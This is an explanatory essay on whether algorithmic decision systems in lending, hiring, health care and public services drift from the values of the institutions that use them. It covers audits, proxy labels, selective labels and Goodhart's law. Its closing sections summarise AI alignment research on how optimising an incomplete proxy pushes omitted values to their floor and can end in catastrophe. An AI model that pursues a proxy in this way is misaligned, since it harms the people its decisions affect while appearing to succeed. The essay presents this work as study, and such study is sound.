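# Do decision-making algorithms drift from the values of the institutions that use them?

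## What counts as drift from an institution's values?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a training course. The institutions that use it usually state the values their decisions should serve. A bank promises fair access to credit, an employer hiring on merit, and a health service treatment according to medical need. Researchers, regulators and courts ask whether the software's decisions match those promises. Many people also suspect that the decisions match them less well over time, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

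*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three ways to use software in decisions. An agency can translate its existing rules into code, as many do for benefits eligibility. It can train a model to imitate the informal judgements of its staff, as in automated essay grading. Or it can search past data for patterns that predict an outcome and base decisions on those predictions, as in credit scoring.

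### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank has records of past loans, including each borrower's income, debts and payment history, and how the loan turned out. Its analysts have chosen one recorded outcome to predict, such as a payment more than 90 days late within two years. This outcome is called the target variable, or label. They have then used the records to fit a model, a formula that estimates how likely the outcome is from the details of an application. The model gives this applicant a score of 7 percent, meaning an estimated 7 percent chance of default. The bank approves applicants whose scores are below some threshold and refuses the rest, though a loan officer may be able to overrule the result.

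The threshold depends on the bank's values, even though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $9,000 when one defaults. At default probability p, its expected profit on a loan is 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p, which reaches zero at p = 0.10. A bank that cares only about profit approves an applicant with a 7 percent chance of default and refuses one with a 13 percent chance. A bank that has also promised to widen access to credit might approve the second applicant too, at an expected loss of $300. The loan records can't determine which of these goals the bank should have.

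Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe much the same chain in public employment services, where a model predicts a job seeker's chance of finding work, the software recommends a treatment such as a training course, and a caseworker decides. They separate the "strategic decision-maker", who chooses the algorithm and its goals, from the "practical decision-maker", who rules on individual cases. The strategist's task is to pick the algorithm A with the highest value of

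F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₙρₙ(A)

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society (such as the change in women's unemployment), and each weight w is how much that statistic matters.

Every system has an objective, because g remains even when every weight is set to zero. Value specification means writing an institution's values into a system as a target, a constraint or a rule that someone can test. An institution that skips this step has still chosen a g, usually whatever was most convenient, such as the outcome its database recorded, the vendor's default setting or the measure that was easiest to compute. The same problem arises with hand-written rules. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that programmers who receive a vague policy have to fill the gaps themselves, and so make policy without the authority to do so.

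In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, the choice was made implicitly, through a presumption. Lindebaum, Glaser and colleagues recount in MIT Sloan Management Review that the government used to compare the income that benefit recipients reported with tax office figures, and staff investigated the discrepancies. The automated system, built to recover more money at lower cost, treated every discrepancy as an overpayment, issued a demand and left the recipient to prove otherwise. The program's stated aim was to recover money that people had received wrongly. But by 2019 it had identified over 734,000 supposed overpayments worth 2 billion Australian dollars, and hundreds of thousands of the people who received demands had been entitled to their benefits.

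The system includes the people who review the algorithm's recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that if reviewers can overrule recommendations without limit, the strategist has no control over which values the decisions reflect. An assessment of drift should therefore compare the institution's values with the final decisions, because a model's raw scores can appear consistent with those values when the decisions do not, or the reverse.

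### Whose values, and how anyone knows them

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defines value-alignment as compliance with the collective values of relevant stakeholders and communities, who may include the people affected by the decisions. An institution's stated values, meaning what it publicly or formally says its decisions should serve, are a narrower standard. A lender whose only stated value is profit could meet that standard completely and still treat people badly. However, outsiders can often look up an institution's stated values.

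Mission statements are probably the weakest evidence of an institution's values because they are vague and easy to publish. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that even private firms need the public to see their power over people as legitimate, since firms that lose legitimacy face lawsuits, resistance and rivals who exploit the loss. This gives firms a motive to profess good values whether or not anyone there holds them. Internal policies are more specific, but outsiders seldom see them. Legal duties are specific and enforceable, but they are minimum standards set by someone else, and they bind some institutions more than others. In the United States, government rules that fail to serve their stated goals can violate due process, while private companies are often free to decide arbitrarily.

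An institution's past conduct is harder to fake than its stated values, but the two can conflict. An employer might say it hires on merit yet have favoured graduates of three universities for twenty years. A model that imitates those hires will match the employer's conduct almost perfectly and contradict its statement, so whether a gap exists depends on which of the two an auditor picks. The statement seems the better choice, because otherwise old favouritism counts as a value that the software has faithfully preserved. But a statement only works as a standard if some decision could violate it, which rules out vague ones such as "we value talent".

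Values also conflict. The bank above cannot maximise both profit and access, and if it has never stated how much of one it would give up for the other (the weights in the formula), an auditor cannot easily show that a threshold of either 0.10 or 0.13 departs from its values. Similarly, in an example from Tschiatschek and colleagues, a caseworker who could predict perfectly who will find work would still not know whether the agency wants only to get the most people employed or also wants certain groups to retrain.

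### What audits count

An institution may care about accuracy, need, due process, access and equality between groups. An audit is a structured test of a system's decisions against a stated standard. That standard could in principle be based on any of these values, but in most audits it is equality between groups.

One reason is that group disparities are easy to count, since the auditor needs only a group label and a yes or no for each person. Checking accuracy is harder because nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Checking need can require someone to visit the applicant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite an automated assessment for state-provided care in which one field asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. An error like that could affect every group equally, in which case a comparison between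 groups would miss it. Barocas and his co-authors also give a second reason, which is that critics who doubt whether a system should exist at all often argue from group disparities because that argument is easier to make. This can backfire, since a firm can equalise its rates without answering the original objection.

Law has reinforced the habit. New York City's rule *Bias Audit* bars employers from using an automated hiring tool if its last audit was more than a year ago. If the tool selects or classifies candidates, the audit must at least calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

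That falls below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. Larger differences may not count if the numbers are small or a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual. The EEOC's guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues* (2023), calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

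A ratio of 0.70 does not show whether the right 42 women got through, or whether the tool caused the difference. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women got through, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, though the difference is only two people. The ratio can also hide a large gap in rejection rates when most people pass. If 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another pass, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the threshold, but the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's. An employer that tossed a coin for every applicant would score close to 1.0 while ignoring merit. Equality between groups also has competing definitions. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) set out to catalogue them in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* because the field's terminology had become "wildly inconsistent".

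In US employment law, a low impact ratio begins an inquiry into disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants. Congress wrote a version into statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes three steps in a claim. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory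 alternative, meaning an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. The impact ratio bears only on the first step. The EEOC guidance held that an employer is in many cases responsible for the software it uses, even if a vendor designed it.

### The first day, the years after, and a yardstick that moves

Drift is the change, after a system starts, in the distance between its decisions and the institution's stated values. V stands for the stated values, Dₜ for the system's decisions at time t, and d(Dₜ, V) for the distance between them on whatever measure an auditor has chosen. The initial gap is d(D₀, V), and drift is d(Dₜ, V) − d(D₀, V). If drift is negative, the decisions have moved closer to the values.

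V is the same in both terms because an institution can also revise its values, from V to V′. The measured distance may then jump even though the software does exactly what it did before, and it would be a mistake to call that drift in the algorithm.

Legal standards in the United States have been changing in this way. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on equal credit opportunity. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page says the rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A credit model with unequal approval rates can therefore face a different federal standard even if none of its approvals change. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate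 liability for effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) stresses that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face such claims. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC nonetheless planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. An employer that drops the four-fifths check in response has changed its standard, though its hiring tool may be the same.

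An auditor can measure the initial gap with one audit near the start, against a clearly defined value, but needs at least two measurements by the same method to detect drift. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.70 in a tool's fourth year can't tell from that figure whether the ratio on the first day was 0.95, 0.70 or 0.50. Coston and colleagues make the related point that a system can pass at one "snapshot in time" and fail soon after, when policy or the population changes.

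Drift can occur even if the algorithm doesn't change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness criteria can drift under a fixed classifier while others cannot, provided that the mix of recorded characteristics stays the same among people with the same group and outcome. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 percent of applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, in each of two groups. In both groups 90 percent would repay, so each group's approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 and the impact ratio is 1. If a factory then closes and the share who would repay falls to 60 percent in one group, that group's approval rate becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60 and the impact ratio drops to 0.80. The model still approves 80 percent of good risks and 30 percent of bad ones in each group, so an auditor would find drift by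 tracking approval rates but not by tracking error rates.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis and colleagues (2025) called disparities that emerge after deployment "fairness drift". The term also covers disparities that shrink. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) found that a disparity had shrunk in the property tax system of Cook County, Illinois, where assessed home values stay fixed between reassessments. In the county's southern suburbs, the over-assessment of cheaper homes fell by nearly a fifth without any change in assessed values, because prices had risen faster in the cheaper neighbourhoods.

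Software from a vendor can also change without any action by the institution using it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months on language models acting as venture-capital screeners. One model was still offered under the same name a year later, but the margin by which it favoured founders from elite universities had fallen to about 80 percent of its original size. A fund using that model could not have detected the change from the first audit.

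Two measurements alone can show that the gap moved, but not why. Liu compared areas that had received Cook County's new valuation model with areas still waiting for it, and found a large fairness gain in Chicago and none in the suburbs, although the same office ran the same system in both. Much of the difference came from the housing market. Attributing drift to the algorithm therefore also requires a comparison with similar decisions made without it over the same period.

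## How does a measurable stand-in replace the goal?

A model can only predict something that somebody has recorded. Employers record sales, hospitals record bills and banks record missed payments, but no database has a column for "good employee", "patient in need" or "creditworthy". Someone has to choose an existing column to stand in for the goal. They do this before the system makes its first decision, so a bad choice creates a gap between the system's target and the institution's goal from the start.

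Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow terms for this from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Operationalising a construct means inferring it from things people can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions that may be false. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness result directly from mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation.

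### How a vague aim becomes a column

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer that wants to hire personable sales staff. The employer struggles to define "personable", let alone measure it, but can easily monitor sales figures. So it defines a good employee as one who sells a lot, and the model ranks applicants by predicted sales. Someone still has to decide whether to count sales over three months or three years, and that choice could favour quite different people.

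Passi and Barocas also followed a real project at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them.

The business team agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person to a dealer likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, and the data scientists said they had too little data. The team turned to credit scores, which mattered a great deal to dealers. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without each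 person's consent. The business analysts pointed to market research, and some word of mouth, suggesting that approval became much more likely above a score of 500, and the team's question changed from who was a good lead to whose credit score was above 500.

Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies". For people with credit scores near 500, the models did little better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. Afterwards one analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one poor credit score from another. His explanation was about the stand-in, credit scores, and no longer addressed what makes a lead good.

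It is hard to say who made the choice. The manager set the aim, the analysts supplied the threshold, and the data scientists ruled out whatever the data could not support. The dealers also influenced it by not sharing their decisions. Passi and Barocas conclude that problem formulations are "rarely worked out with explicit normative considerations in mind".

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. The data scientists cared whether a target captured the right concept, but they weighed that against how easily they could predict it, explain it, maintain it and reuse it elsewhere. Several were stricter about prediction than about meaning. One required an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project, which means the model must rank a random person who has the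 outcome above a random person who doesn't at least 70% of the time. Another, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that target. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these habits are. Still, a team that sets a fixed minimum for predictive performance but is flexible about meaning will often choose a convenient target over a more faithful one.

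### The health programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, they and other payers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

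Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools. They worked with a large academic hospital and compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Outsiders usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, but these researchers also had its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

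The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. Measuring severity is a useful check because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. A simulation then removed the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

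The cause was the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next. It was well calibrated for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same spending in either group. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

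Even an accurate model can do this. Suppose Ruth and Carol are equally ill. Ruth lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, and her recorded costs are $10,000. Carol can't easily get to appointments, and hers are $7,000. If the model predicts both figures exactly and the programme admits anyone at $8,000 or more, Ruth gets a place and Carol does not. If Carol's costs are always 70 percent of Ruth's for the same illness, Carol qualifies only once she is as ill as Ruth would be at about $11,400 (8,000 / 0.7). Lowering the cut-off to $7,000 would admit Carol, but it would also admit people with Ruth's access to care who cost $7,500 and are less ill than Carol.

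Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the outcome each model was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
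|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, but the group then accounted for less of the spending that a health system might hope to reduce. An institution that cares about both illness and spending could use figures like these to decide how much weight to give each.

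Predicting cost was a defensible choice. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries also judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost when it compared ten widely used ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the validity tests that Jacobs and Wallach recommend, and cost does reasonably well on two of them. Because sicker patients generally cost more, cost tends to agree with other measures of the same construct and to predict related outcomes. It does worse on content validity, the test of whether a measure captures every relevant aspect of the construct, because a bill does not include care that a patient needed but never received.

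Doctors corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, at its actual enrollment rates, 18.3 percent would have been Black, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. In a test on existing data, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.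 When the paper appeared, they were still working on a version for general use.

### When the label leaves something out

Using cost as the label for need was an example of the error researchers call label bias. Using arrests as the label for crime is another common example, since police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime and watch some groups more closely than others. Passi and Barocas note that developers usually test a model on records with the same flaw, so the reported accuracy measures how well the model predicts arrests rather than crime.

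A label can also be accurate but leave out things the institution values. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the established term "omitted payoffs" for this. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh both the defendant's liberty and the risk of a new offence. A model that predicts only the offence leaves out the defendant's liberty, however good its data.

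University financial aid is a starker case, which Passi and Barocas take from earlier writers. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant would need to enrol. A university could spend $20,000 on full tuition for one poor student, or offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay the remaining $15,000 every year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. The prediction may be excellent, and enrolment is easy to record correctly, but the calculation leaves out any promise the university has made to admit students regardless of means.

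One way to find such omissions is to consider what would still worry you if a model could predict its label perfectly. *Ground(less) Truth* credits this "Oracle Test" to Chouldechova and colleagues. A model that forecast cost perfectly would still exclude Carol, and one that forecast enrolment perfectly would still send the aid to the wealthier students. Better prediction can't fix either problem, because the fault is in what the model predicts or in what the institution does with the prediction.

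### People missing from the records

Other problems arise because the records cover only some people. A bank never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If prejudiced managers decided whom to hire, a model trained on the resulting records may copy their prejudice, but Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this depends on what the model predicts.

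In their model, adapted here to hiring, a manager hires an applicant when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Y is job performance. X is what the records contain, and U is what the manager noticed but nobody recorded, such as how the interview went. R is 1 for members of a group the manager is prejudiced against and 0 for everyone else. The left side is the manager's best estimate of performance, c is the normal threshold, and τ is the amount prejudice adds to it.

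Suppose job applicants in groups A and B have identical records. In each group, a third have a 40 percent chance of doing the job well, a third have a 60 percent chance and a third have an 80 percent chance. The manager can tell each applicant's chance from the interview, and hires As at 60 percent or above but Bs only at 80 percent. The hired As succeed 70 percent of the time on average, and the hired Bs 80 percent. A model that predicts performance from these employees' records has no data from the interviews, so it scores every new A applicant 0.70 and every new B applicant 0.80. It ranks the Bs higher because the manager hired only the strongest of them.

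Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, as τ increases, the predictions for the disfavoured group stay the same or rise, while those for everyone else do not change. With the same applicants, other training choices carry the prejudice into the predictions.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Only people hired | 0.70 | 0.80 |
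| The manager's decision to hire | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as a failure | All applicants | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The employer in the previous section, which favoured three universities for twenty years, would be in the second row if it trained a model to imitate its past hiring decisions. It might avoid some of that favouritism by training the model to predict how its employees performed instead.

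The same reasoning applies to police searches, except that prejudice there adds people to the records. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband on them less often, so a model trained on the search results gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores. Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York City's records of street stops from 2008 to 2013. They selectively removed searches to create data sets with more or less bias. As the bias grew, a model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model that predicted the search itself placed more there. Because they built the bias into the data themselves, the exercise confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often it occurs.

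Bias reversal still leaves the model inaccurate. In the hiring example, the true average is 0.60 in both groups, so the model overrates the As by 0.10 and the Bs by 0.20. The reversal also requires the model to use group membership or infer it from other inputs. If the model can infer it only partly, the bias may go in either direction. Perhaps most importantly, the proof depends on the outcome being measured without prejudice. If the manager who distrusted Bs at the interview also writes their performance reviews, the label is biased too, and the model may again be biased against Bs.

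### Why more data can make things worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model more inputs can worsen its predictions of the true outcome when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every input they have because they expect extra information to improve predictions or at worst do nothing, which is reasonable when the label is the true outcome.

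Suppose two people have three past arrests each. One lives where police make an arrest for every second offence, and the other where they make one for every fourth, so the first has probably committed 6 offences and the second 12. If the average in both places is 8 offences, and people tend to move halfway back towards the average, their expected future offences are 7 and 10. But their expected future arrests are 3.5 and 2.5, because police catch more of the offences in the first neighbourhood. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input therefore predicts arrests better, but ranks the less active offender as the greater risk. Without that input, it would score the two people the same, which is closer to the truth, though still wrong.

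Zanger-Tishler and colleagues generalize this to any model trained on a proxy. If, among people with the same values for the model's existing inputs, an extra input is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome (or the reverse), the model predicts the true outcome at least as well without that input, and usually better. The proof requires the model's predictions to be linear in the extra input. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to give the model more data is right.

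They tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year and enrolled more Black patients. Their evidence on crime is weaker because nobody has a record of true offending, so they had to simulate it. The same problem makes the condition hard to apply in practice, since a developer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy but usually has to assume how it relates to the truth.

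### Do better labels solve the problem?

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and the 84 percent reduction is good evidence for this claim. It came from changing the outcome the algorithm predicted and required no new fairness technique. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues add that an institution that can't afford to measure the true outcome for everyone might measure it for a sample and use those results to check which inputs help.

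Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that some mismatch would remain even with perfect records. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained in the mid-1990s to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But a more readable model trained on the same data contained the strange rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors had often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the predictions would have given asthmatics low priority for a bed.

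The developers in this case wanted to predict death, and their label was death itself rather than a convenient substitute. There is no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. But the doctors needed to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care. No hospital can record that, and a hospital could get closer only by withholding treatment from asthmatics. Tal calls the difference between an ideal label and the quantity decision-makers care about "target specification bias".

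Tal argues that calling a model accurate because it finds patterns in the actual world, as machine learning is meant to do, confuses the label with the thing it stands for. He compares the problem to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and allow for it. Developers could similarly state which conditions they want to hold equal, study how real care differs from them, and report a model's accuracy with a margin for what they do not know. This takes medical knowledge, because more records from the same hospital would only repeat the pattern.

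The kind of decision probably determines how much of the mismatch remains. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues separate decisions that grant an opportunity from those that intervene to reduce a risk. A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan, and its records show this for past borrowers but not for the people it refused. A hospital wants to know how a patient would fare without special treatment, which its records can't show for anyone who received it. Tal's argument therefore seems stronger in medicine and social services than in lending.

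No measurement can settle whether a construct is the right target. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that reviewers should ask this as well as whether the data capture the construct. The care management programme needed to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and developers then used cost to represent need. Replacing cost with a count of illnesses fixes the second step but still assumes that the sickest patients would benefit most from a dedicated nurse.

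## When does optimising a stand-in make things worse?

The usual argument that the gap between a poor stand-in and the goal will grow comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to this argument, the harder someone optimises a stand-in, the less closely it tracks the goal.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart's law is now better known in a version that Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

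*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can go wrong. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, so a bank that tests fifty credit models and keeps the best will probably find that it does a little worse in use than in the test. In the extremal variant, a pattern breaks down outside the range where people observed it, as might happen if a bank that has only made small loans used the same model for very large ones. In the causal variant, the institution tries to improve an outcome by changing a measure that doesn't cause it. People with long credit histories tend to repay, but opening accounts for people to lengthen their histories wouldn't make them more reliable. In the adversarial variant, other people manipulate the measure for their own ends, as borrowers do when they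 tidy up their finances just before applying.

### When pushing on a flawed measure still helps

Suppose a bank's test score for a candidate model equals the model's true quality plus an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves and the errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality, then on average four fifths of the winning model's test-score lead over the average candidate is real. Testing more candidates increases the real and illusory parts of the lead together, but slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the winner's expected lead among N candidates as proportional to √(2 ln N) when N is large, so testing 10,000 models instead of 100 makes the lead only about 1.4 times as big.

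*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. As selection narrows to the very top scorers, the score becomes less useful for telling which model is better, but the average quality of the selected models keeps rising.

Choosing the model with the best score can be useless or even harmful if huge errors are more common than huge merits. A model accidentally given a column filled in after borrowers defaulted would get a nearly perfect test score but be useless for new applicants. The more models the bank tests, the more likely the winner is to have a fault like this. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it does harm, and prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct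 an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, so the average quality of the top scorers falls towards zero.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

A measure can also leave something out altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case with a model that has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and each attribute has a floor, bᵢ.
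- The institution's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit nothing can improve unless something else gets worse.
- The machine receives a proxy utility that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and that rises with each of those.
- The machine changes the world step by step and pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

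If this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is provably at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the process would not yet have settled.

Suppose a lender values accurate decisions, x, and fair treatment of applicants, y, which includes checking refusals and answering appeals. Each unit of x or y takes one employee, and the lender can hire up to ten. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so the first employee on a task adds more value than the ninth. The lender starts with two employees on each task and adopts a proxy that measures only x.

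| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Spare budget goes to accuracy | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| One employee moves from y to x | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| The last one moves too | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The first six hires are pure gain because the money was idle. After that, every addition to x comes out of y, and at (8, 2) a small shift from y to x loses twice as much value as it adds. The proxy improves throughout, so a lender that watches only the proxy sees no sign of trouble. The process never reaches the best allocation, (5, 5), which is worth 4.47.

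### When total utility falls

The lender still ends up better off than it began, at 3.16 compared with 2.83. If it had started at (4, 4), worth 4.00, the same optimisation would have left it worse off. The theorem about floors therefore doesn't establish that optimisation does harm on balance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility u, optimising the proxy eventually lowers utility to u or below if the minimum value of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

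They also give sufficient conditions for compactness. The return on each attribute, relative to its cost, must diminish towards zero. The attributes must contribute separately to utility and to cost, and the cost of one more unit of any attribute must never fall below some positive amount. The lender example, with its square roots and fixed wages, meets these conditions. Its losses stay modest because y can't go below zero, but if the treatment of applicants could keep getting worse, the losses would have no limit.

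### What newer results add

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's 2026 objection that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could include every attribute and still oversimplify. The lender's case suggests that including every attribute may not help much. The proxy x + 0.9y gives fair treatment nearly equal weight, but its maximum is still (10, 0), because an employee always scores more by adding to x than to y.

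Cross and colleagues find conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic. In their simplest setting, there are a finite number of states, none of which people consider perfect, and misjudging just one is enough. They describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings. A system could agree with its designers about three of them but wrongly give the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They prove only that such a proxy can pass the designers' test, and don't establish how often training would produce one.

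Another mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a three-state example that fits a job centre fairly well. A waiting client scores 0 a week and has, say, a 1 percent chance each week of getting onto a training course. A week on the course scores −1. The client can then start a job, which scores 100, and the next client begins to wait. Moving people on promptly scores 99 points every 102 weeks on average, or 0.97 a week.

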